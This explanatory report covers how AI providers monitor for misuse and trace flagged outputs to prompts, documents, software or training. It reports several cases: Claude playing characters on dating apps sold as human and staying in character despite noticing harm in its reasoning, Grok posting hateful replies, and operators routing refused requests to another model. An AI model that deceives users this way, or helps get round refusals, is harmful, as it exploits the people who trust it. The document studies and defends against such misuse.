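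| Volume | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, to copy Claude's abilities into another model | A company with a popular product |
| Shared infrastructure | About 70 supposedly independent news sites on one hosting set-up | Unrelated customers of the same hosting firm |
| Repeated aim | Batches of exactly 50 political posts written to look spontaneous | An advertising agency's standard template |

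A single signal is weak evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a certain behaviour appears in 80% of malicious accounts and 5% of ordinary ones. Only about one in 6,000 accounts with that behaviour is malicious. If there are five such behaviours and they are independent, about 33% of malicious accounts show all five, compared with three in 10 million ordinary accounts. In that case, 91% of the accounts that show all five are malicious.

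In practice the behaviours occur together. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a security tester who does all five for good reasons, malicious accounts fall from 91% to about 3% of the accounts that show all five. So a person usually has to investigate before the company acts.

### Clio, account signals and tips

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps its investigators follow, in order: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection draws on automated tools, enforcement staff, partners and public information.

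One of the tools is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to find patterns in conversations without showing analysts who took part. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
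4. The system hides groups that come from too few users, since a small group could identify someone.

An analyst might notice that a group of exchanges labeled "short political posts in the voice of ordinary voters" has grown tenfold in a week. To ban anyone, the company then has to trace the group back to accounts, so hiding identities protects users during the search but not during the investigation. Grouping by meaning can also put a scam in the same group as similar but honest uses.

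According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators used Clio, classifiers and the summary-based method described earlier to look for misuse in more conversations than people could read.

Other signals come from the account. In one biology case, the user signed up with a randomly generated email address shortly before starting work, and logged in through proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) that were also used by accounts Anthropic had already banned. Such details can link accounts whose conversations have nothing in common, but they don't prove misuse, because many people use proxies for privacy.

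Outside tips led to two of the September cases. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing Kenyan political posts. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner exposed a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic built automated detection for both operations only after the tips.

### From a flag to a ban

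A flag on one exchange can also start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus to affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned at a military research institute.

Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers had added a route that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

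A ban therefore delays an operation more than it ends it, and much of the lasting benefit comes from the "strengthen" step, in which the company uses what it learned to build new detectors. Banning the first account immediately may also warn the operator before investigators find the rest, while waiting leaves victims exposed. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

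### A dating fraud and a network of fake newsrooms

The September report describes a fraud that would be very hard to detect from any one conversation. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three in four profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages.

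The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The exchanges didn't show that users believed the character was a real person or had to pay to keep talking. The evidence of deception was in the apps' advertising, payment system and developer documents. In a few conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character in its reply. A monitor that read the reasoning might have flagged those cases.

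Anthropic attributes the operation to the studio, and it banned accounts held by the studio's employees. It doesn't explain what first drew attention to the operation, but it says that most of the accounts came through known proxy networks and that general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

Investigators had much more public material to examine from the second operation, which ran about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the Claude account behind the sites while investigating influence operations in the region.

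The operators had registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together. This let investigators connect the sites to one Claude account and then, with less certainty, to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. They couldn't establish who had paid for the articles. Some of the content favoured the Congolese government, but they found no evidence that any government had directed it.

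### When the account holder is the victim

An API key is a secret code that a company's software sends with each request so the AI provider knows which customer to bill. If someone steals the key, the provider attributes the thief's requests to that customer.

In a series of intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to target other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate campaign, a hacktivist used stolen keys for a month and mixed malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic.

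Banning an account whose key was stolen could shut down the victim's own products, while the attacker moves to another key. A better response is to cancel the key, tell the owner and keep the logs. The provider can then compare the suspicious requests with the owner's usual locations, working hours and tasks. The account name identifies only the victim, so evidence about the attacker has to come from the requests and the computers that sent them.

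People with authorised access can also misuse keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. An outside tip revealed it in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

Even without theft, one account doesn't always correspond to one person. An account in the September report relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, so evidence against one customer was little help in judging the others. Banning one account would hardly have slowed a single operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29.

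### What 832 banned accounts showed

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

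They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with separate parts for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts because multiplying them would hide serious cases. For example, an account with no known victim might score 8 out of 10 for threat, 9 for Claude's contribution and 0 for impact, which gives a total of 17 but a product of 0. The score therefore ranks cases by how much concern they deserve and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

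Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 of the 832 (67%) developed malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which probably rates both Claude's contribution and the impact higher for work inside a live network.

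Traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were of little use. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remaining parts, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The 2025 espionage group had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction, which a monitor that counts suspicious techniques would miss.

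The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues suggest that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample may also skew the results, because they chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may favour long or elaborate operations, and one attacker may hold several accounts. The figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could study, so they can't show how common such attackers are among all users.

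### How other companies' reports compare

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mainly covers scams and covert influence operations. Anthropic's September report also covers cyberattacks, surveillance, biology, conventional weapons and attempts to copy its models. The difference may have more to do with what each company chose to publish than with how people misuse its products. Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical. Google's 2026 contribution includes a threat tracker on model copying, which also takes up a large part of Anthropic's report.

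One of OpenAI's cases also began with an ordinary task, editing reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked for help editing status reports about a wider set of covert operations, and these reports gave OpenAI evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

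OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and may involve several AI models. In Anthropic's dating case, for example, the studio used one company's model for conversation and others for pictures and suggested replies, so each provider saw only part of the fraud. Sharing web addresses and account details between companies can therefore reveal operations that none would recognise alone, as the tip about Kenya did.

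### The operations nobody counts

These reports can't show what share of malicious operations the companies detect, because they leave out the operations that nobody noticed. If a company finds 50 operations in one year and 100 in the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

Tips from outsiders can help a company estimate roughly what share of operations its monitors miss. Suppose outsiders report 20 operations and the company's own monitors had already flagged five of them. If the 20 are typical, the monitors catch about 25% of all operations, which is their recall. But outsiders mostly find operations with a public trace, such as fake news sites, and would probably never see someone privately planning a fraud. A company could test recall more directly by having its own staff run harmless imitations of known operations and checking how many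 its monitors flag.

Published successes also give little information about false alarms. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated every link to those institutions as misuse would have been wrong in most of these cases.

### How long to keep the logs

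A monitor can't connect requests made days apart if the provider deletes each exchange immediately. Many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor replies. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their data.

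Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A monitor that checks one version at a time can't detect the pattern. The company's August risk report also argues that logs protect customers. According to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had caught several attacks made through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests.

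Developers can also use logs to check for past mistakes. When Anthropic switched off its biology classifiers for contractors, as described earlier, the same setting stopped it from recording flags. It later ran a new classifier over the stored transcripts. The classifier flagged 62, excluding those of authorised testers, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

The objection is that stored conversations can leak, and that some customers may not be free to share them. Law firms hold privileged documents, drug companies hold safety reports, and banks have strict rules about who may see certain information. Anthropic's rule addressed part of this. It barred employees from reading the conversations by default, allowed human review only through a controlled process such as an automated flag, and required every access to be recorded. But the data still left the customer's control,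 and flagged conversations could be kept for more than 30 days.

Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that the decision to require data logs could "pose real risks to our business success", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Customers can keep the data themselves or hold the encryption keys.

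*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved in the same direction in September after pushback from businesses. Under the resulting system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep the logs and deal with the flags, as described at the start. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that eligible customers can have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system is ready. By Anthropic's own reasoning, its monitors would be weaker for those customers in the meantime.

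Sending flags to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's key, but it tips off the offender when the customer is running the operation. This risk is real, since the platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Limiting it depends largely on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

Thirty days is also a compromise. It would cover the whole three-week misuse of the stolen key, but only part of an influence operation that runs for months. A patient attacker could leave more than a month between related requests. Keeping conversations longer would reveal more of these cases, but it would also mean storing far more innocent conversations.

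### When a flag should reach the police

A ban removes access to one service but leaves the person free to act, so whether to call the police is a separate decision. Calling the police is also harder to undo, because a company can restore an account within minutes, while a police visit based on a mistaken flag may do lasting harm.

One way to set a threshold is to compare the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm that a referral would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm it would do to an innocent person. A referral does more good than harm on average if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

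*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The threshold is about 2% if *H* is 50 times *C*, as it might be for a planned killing, and 50% if the two are equal, as they might be for a small fraud. A low threshold doesn't justify automatic referrals, because a reviewer can often rule out fiction, research or a joke by reading the conversation. *H* also depends on whether the police can act. They can act on a threat that names a person, a place and a date, but may not be able to act on a vague one from an untraceable account. If a threat is immediate, the company can't spend ten days mapping accounts before referring it.

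The company also has to consider which authority would receive a report. In several of the September cases, the operators appeared to work for police or security services, including a Chinese cyber police unit that monitored dissidents. Reporting every flag to the user's local police would have been useless in those cases, and in others it could expose a dissident to the government they were criticising.

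Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it doesn't claim they meant harm and because identifying them could endanger them. It told government authorities about the chikungunya work, but for other cases its September report mostly says that it shared information "where appropriate". The company hasn't published a threshold for referring cases, so outsiders can't judge whether it refers too many or too few.

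## Tracing a flagged output through prompt, documents and software, 2023 to 2026

The cause of a flagged output may be a line in the system prompt, a retrieved document or a fault in the surrounding software, and many flagged outputs involve no malicious user. A team can often find the cause by replaying the recorded request.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return opened software within 60 days. The shop doesn't accept opened software at all, and a monitor flags the claim as unsupported. The team could proceed as follows:

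1. Confirm that the flag is right, by having a person read the exchange and the returns policy.
2. Recover the full record of the request: the model version, system prompt, documents, tool calls and sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token.
3. Replay the request unchanged, many times, to measure how often the false claim appears.
4. Change one condition, such as a single sentence of the prompt, and replay it as many times again.
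5. Run the same request on the last version of the product that worked.
6. Repair the cause and keep the request as a regression test, which the team reruns after every later change.

If the failures began suddenly on a known date, it is usually quicker to compare versions before testing individual sentences.

### What a trace has to record

A trace is a record of the steps that software takes to answer one request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for traces, began work on generative AI in April 2024, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. (A "span" there is the record of one step, not a stretch of marked text.)

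| Part of the request | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The name requested and the name of the model that answered | A request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613" |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling limits, any seed | Different settings can change the failure rate |
| Text | System prompt, earlier messages, response | A replay needs the exact input |
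| Documents | Search query, and each document's ID and relevance score | The search may have returned the wrong text |
| Tools | Definitions, arguments and results | A tool may have supplied the false statement |
| Ending | Why the model stopped | A length limit may have cut off a qualification |

Software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions leaves the system prompt, messages and response out of the trace by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A team that keeps this default can tell which model answered but can't replay the request. For live products that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, with a reference in the trace.

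Even a complete set of these fields may not be enough. A document's ID is little help if the shop has since edited the document, so the team should also save the document's text or version number. The team also needs the release number of its own application, which these fields don't include.

The format is still changing. Version 1.37 replaced separate records for each message with three fields for instructions, input and output. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A company that stores traces for a long time should therefore record which version of the format each trace uses.

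### Why one replay proves little

Because sampling is random, the same request can produce a false answer one time and a correct one the next. Suppose the false claim about opened software appears in 20 of 100 replays. The team suspects a sentence in the system prompt, "Always give the customer a definite answer." It deletes the sentence, replays the request once and gets a correct answer. This is very weak evidence that the sentence caused the false claim, because the original prompt also gives a correct answer 80% of the time.

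The team then runs the shortened prompt 100 times and finds the false claim in five responses. The failure rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. If the removed sentence had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about one such test in 450, so the sentence very probably contributes to the failure.

The number of runs matters even more when the team tests many sentences. With ten runs each, deleting an irrelevant sentence would produce ten correct answers about 11% of the time, so about two out of 20 such deletions would appear to eliminate the error. It makes sense to pick candidates with short tests and then confirm the best one with fresh runs.

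The five remaining failures may have another cause, or they may be the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, even a perfect repair would leave about five flags per 100 responses. The team should read those five responses before looking for a second cause.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness by making the model choose its most probable token each time, but it can also hide the failure. A failure that occurs in 20% of responses may never occur in the most probable one, however many times the team replays the request. Reusing the recorded seed can help, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as more likely to give the same result.

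Reproducing a rare failure takes far more runs. If the false claim appears once in 1,000 responses, 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. A team would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Comparing versions also requires repeated runs. If 16 changes separate the last good version from the current one, the team can test the version in the middle to find which half contains the fault, then repeat the process on that half. This takes four comparisons, provided one change caused the whole problem. A company that rents its model should run both versions during the same period, in case the supplier changes something between runs.

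### Searching a prompt for the smallest change that helps

In January 2026, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, automated the search for the responsible part of a prompt. A prompt counterfactual is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings the rate of a flagged trait below a chosen threshold. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing only some of its members isn't enough. The search works like this:

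1. Run the original prompt many times and have a classifier score the outputs. Continue only if the rate is above the threshold.
2. Hide each word in turn behind underscores, and run each altered prompt the same number of times.
3. Record every single word whose removal brings the rate below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, smaller ones first, until the search has found enough explanations or runs out of time.

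For toxicity, the team ran 1,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark 100 times each on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Most prompts never produced a toxic output. For those that produced toxic outputs most often, the researchers searched for words whose removal brought the rate below 5 in 100.

One prompt concerned the news site Breitbart and a call to fly the Confederate flag. Llama's continuations were toxic in 9 of 100 runs and OLMo's in 6. With OLMo, hiding "Confederate" reduced the count to 0 and hiding "Breitbart" to 1, so these words are plausible causes. But with Llama, hiding the prompt's first word, "Under", also reduced the count to 0.

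The word "under" isn't offensive, but hiding it damages the sentence, and the model may then produce a different kind of text. For Llama, the search found an average of five explanations per toxic prompt, the most it could return, and nearly all were single words. Many different small changes to these prompts could therefore suppress the toxicity, so a word's appearance in the results doesn't show that its meaning caused the toxic output.

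The threshold can also be too close to the original rate. If OLMo's true rate on the Breitbart prompt is 6%, the unchanged prompt would score below 5 in 100 about 28% of the time. Counts of 0 or 1 are much harder to attribute to chance, so a team should consider how far the rate fell as well as whether it fell below the threshold.

Goethals and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help in practice. OLMo's responses were toxic 3.0% of the time when they built new prompts around words from the explanations, and 2.3% of the time when they used words from the most toxic prompts as a whole. With only 100 samples of each kind, this difference could easily be chance.

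In a separate test on stories, they reworded the sentences the search had identified as causing negative sentiment. The average negative score fell from 0.39 to 0.28, but rewording randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewording in general. A team that wants to attribute a flagged output to a particular sentence needs the same kind of control, such as deleting other sentences of similar length.

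The method also takes a lot of computation. For a 20-word prompt and 100 runs per version, the first pass alone needs 2,100 outputs, and testing every pair of words would add 19,000. For a system prompt of several pages, it makes more sense to remove whole sentences or sections first and then search within the one that matters.

### Measuring the influence of each passage

Chatbots that answer from documents often have dozens of passages in their input. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how much each passage contributed to a response. It removes random sets of passages and calculates how probable the original response is without them. It does this without generating new responses.

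For each set, let *v*ᵢ be 1 if passage *i* stays and 0 if the method removes it, and let *p* be the probability of the original response given the passages that remain. ContextCite then fits

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

The weight *w*ᵢ is the influence of passage *i*. The logarithm converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, as a sum can. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few passages matter to any one statement. This lets ContextCite get useful estimates from a few dozen removals even when there are many more passages.

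Suppose the chatbot's false statement has a probability of 0.80 with all passages present. Without a passage from an old returns policy, the probability drops to 0.02. On the logarithmic scale it falls from 1.39 to −3.89, so the old policy has a weight of about 5.3. If removing a passage about delivery times lowers the probability only to 0.78, that passage has a weight of about 0.1, so the team would look at the old policy first.

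The source checks described earlier find passages that support a statement, but the model may have taken the statement from somewhere else. ContextCite measures whether a passage influenced the model's output. A passage can have a large weight even if the model misread it, so a large weight doesn't show that the passage supports the statement.

A sum of separate weights can be misleading when passages duplicate each other. If two copies of the old policy are present, removing either one may change very little, because the other still supplies the false rule. Random removal will sometimes take out both and reveal their joint effect, but the fit then divides that effect between them. An investigator should therefore remove all similar passages together and replay the request. ContextCite also needs the model's probability for a given text, which many rented models don't provide. Without it,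 the team can still remove passages and count failures, but this takes many more runs.

### Missing, ignored and wrong documents

A false answer from a document-based chatbot can result from three different retrieval faults, and each needs its own repair.

| Fault | What the trace contains | Test | Likely repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing document | No passage with the correct answer | Add the right passage and replay | Add it to the collection or improve the search |
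| Ignored document | The right passage, but an answer that conflicts with it | Change a fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes | Shorten or reorder the context, or change the instructions |
| Wrong document | A false, outdated or irrelevant passage that matches the answer | Remove the passage and replay | Correct the source or restrict the search |

If adding the right passage lowers the failure rate sharply, the next step is to find out why the search didn't return it. The passage may be missing from the collection, or the search may have ranked it sixth when the application gives the model only five passages. The recorded query and scores help distinguish these cases.

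If the team suspects the chatbot ignored a document, it could change "opened software cannot be returned" to "opened software can be returned within 45 days". If the chatbot still answers 60 days, it isn't using the passage. The team can then supply that passage alone. If the answer becomes correct, other material in the context was probably interfering. If the answer is still wrong, the model may be relying on something it learned in training, which the next section covers.

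An answer based on a wrong document can pass the source checks described earlier. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a public example in July 2025. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt to deal with this, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

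### Finding the faulty step in an agent's work

An agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching, running code and passing work to other agents, before it produces the flagged output. The error in that output often began at an earlier step. For example, an agent that writes a false sales figure at step 40 may have opened the wrong spreadsheet at step 11.

Another model can read the trace to find the cause, but published results are poor. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but a model's answer is still best treated as a lead to check by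 replay.

To find the step where an agent's run went wrong, the team restarts the agent from saved points and measures how often it succeeds from each. If it succeeds in 80 of 100 runs started just before step 11 but only 10 of 100 started just after it, that step probably caused most of the failures. In a 40-step run, repeatedly halving the range of steps would find a single sharp drop in about six comparisons. The team can then correct the suspected step and run the rest of the task to test whether it was the cause. Halving works less well if several small mistakes each lower the success rate a little.

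Replaying an agent can also have real effects, such as sending the same email or placing the same order 100 times. Supplying the recorded tool results avoids this until the agent makes a call it didn't make originally. After that, the team needs a copy of the environment that is isolated from real systems.

### Grok: instructions outside the model

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as enterprise software. Users of the social network X noticed first. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI traced the behaviour to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, that had bypassed its code review. The company didn't publish the wording of the change or name the person who made it.

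xAI promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss. Many of these replies were coherent and cited statistics, so a toxicity classifier might well have passed them. A measure of how relevant a response is to its prompt, like the one in LangKit, would have had a better chance.

The second incident had a different cause. Late on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input added old instructions to its prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X.

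xAI removed instructions in a series of experiments and identified three as the cause: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human while keeping things engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to repeat hateful views already present in a thread. An investigator who regenerated a reply without its thread might have seen nothing wrong.

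Other services that used Grok's models were unaffected, which also suggested that the cause was outside the model. xAI deleted the instructions, removed the code that had added them, and retested the system on simulations of the posts that had triggered the replies. Deleting only the three lines would have left in place the code that let old instructions into the prompt.

xAI's accounts don't make clear what raised the alarm in July. The later one reports that the company "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July. Its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, says that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts since "being made aware of the content". This suggests that any earlier check on Grok's posts was inadequate, although antisemitic abuse is something toxicity classifiers exist to detect.

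After the May incident, xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could review them. But Willison found that the line about political correctness didn't appear in the published history. A file of approved prompts doesn't include text that code adds later, so a trace has to store the complete prompt as the model received it.

### Anthropic in 2025: three faults at once

Users also reported problems at Anthropic, but the company took much longer to find the cause. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes faults that made Claude's answers worse at various times in August and September. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month.

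The first fault began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others got none.

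An average over all traffic can hide such a fault. If the wrong server handled 0.8% of requests and lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, the overall average would fall by only 0.16 points. Comparing results by server type would show the drop much more clearly, but this requires a trace that records which server handled each request.

The second fault was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer. This symptom was distinctive, and Anthropic reversed the faulty change on 2 September, eight days after making it. It then added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

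The third fault was much harder to isolate. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and without it that bug began to affect answers.

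The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and later found complaints about Opus 3 that matched it. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

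Anthropic's tests before release had missed the three faults, partly because Claude often gets the final answer right despite a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples to replay. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so it was hard to link the complaints to any one change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

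### A comparable case in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes another set of overlapping problems. The causes were in the products built around the model, and the company could quickly rule out the model and its servers because customers who used Claude directly through the API were unaffected.

| Change | Effect | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
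| Lower default reasoning effort, 4 March | Answers seemed less intelligent | 34 days |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, 26 March | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 15 days |
| Word limits in the system prompt, 16 April | Worse programming | 4 days |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, accepting slightly weaker answers in return for speed because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. It reversed the decision after users objected. Replaying a request could not have settled whether the change was a mistake, because the software was doing what its developers intended.

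The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn of the session too. A replay in a new session would therefore have worked normally. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions where staff tested the product. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

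For the third change, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each. The line at fault limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of tests before release had found no problem, but a broader set of tests included one on which performance fell by 3%. Random variation can easily hide small drops like this. If a model normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, a team would need roughly 1,400 independent runs of each version before a fall to 77% exceeded the usual margin of error.

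Anthropic plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. During the investigation, it had two Claude models review the code that contained the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic didn't report how often such reviews raise false alarms on sound code.

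## Tracing a behaviour to training and internal features, 2024 to 2026

If a model keeps producing a false or abusive output after a team has cleaned the prompt, supplied the right documents and reverted to an earlier software release, the cause is probably in what the model computes as it answers or in the training that set its weights. A company that pays for access to a closed model can see neither, so most of the work below can be done only by model developers and people who run open models.

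Researchers look for three things, and each supports a different response.

| Finding | How to test it | What a team can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feature that predicts the failure | Compare its activity on bad and good outputs | Raise flags |
| A feature that changes the failure when altered | Turn it up or down, replay the request, and compare with random changes | Suppress the failure while the model runs |
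| A training cause whose removal prevents the failure | Retrain without the data or reward | Repair the next model |

Being able to predict an error from a model's activations does not always make it possible to correct the error by changing them. Roy and colleagues, for example, could predict many of a model's wrong answers from its activations, but steering the activations corrected none of them.

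### Why pretraining produces false statements

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this stage leads models to make false statements even if the text contains none.

They start by using the model as a classifier. Suppose there are |*V*| valid statements on some subject and |*E*| plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Its test set is half valid training text and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

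generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small. The last term, δ, compares how often training text and the model's own text score above the cut-off, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small too. No pattern connects a name to a birthday, so the classifier can't recognise the right date for someone the training text never mentions. By the formula, the model will often generate wrong dates for such people.

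Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

That figure leaves out some correction terms, which matter when there is little data. With 100 million training examples, they lower the bound from 20% to about 18%, before subtracting δ. With 10,000 examples, they come to more than 90 percentage points, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

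Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as references to books and articles, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The model may be a poor way of storing or processing some kinds of information. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. A document or search tool could help a model answer a question about a rare birthday, but wouldn't help it count letters.

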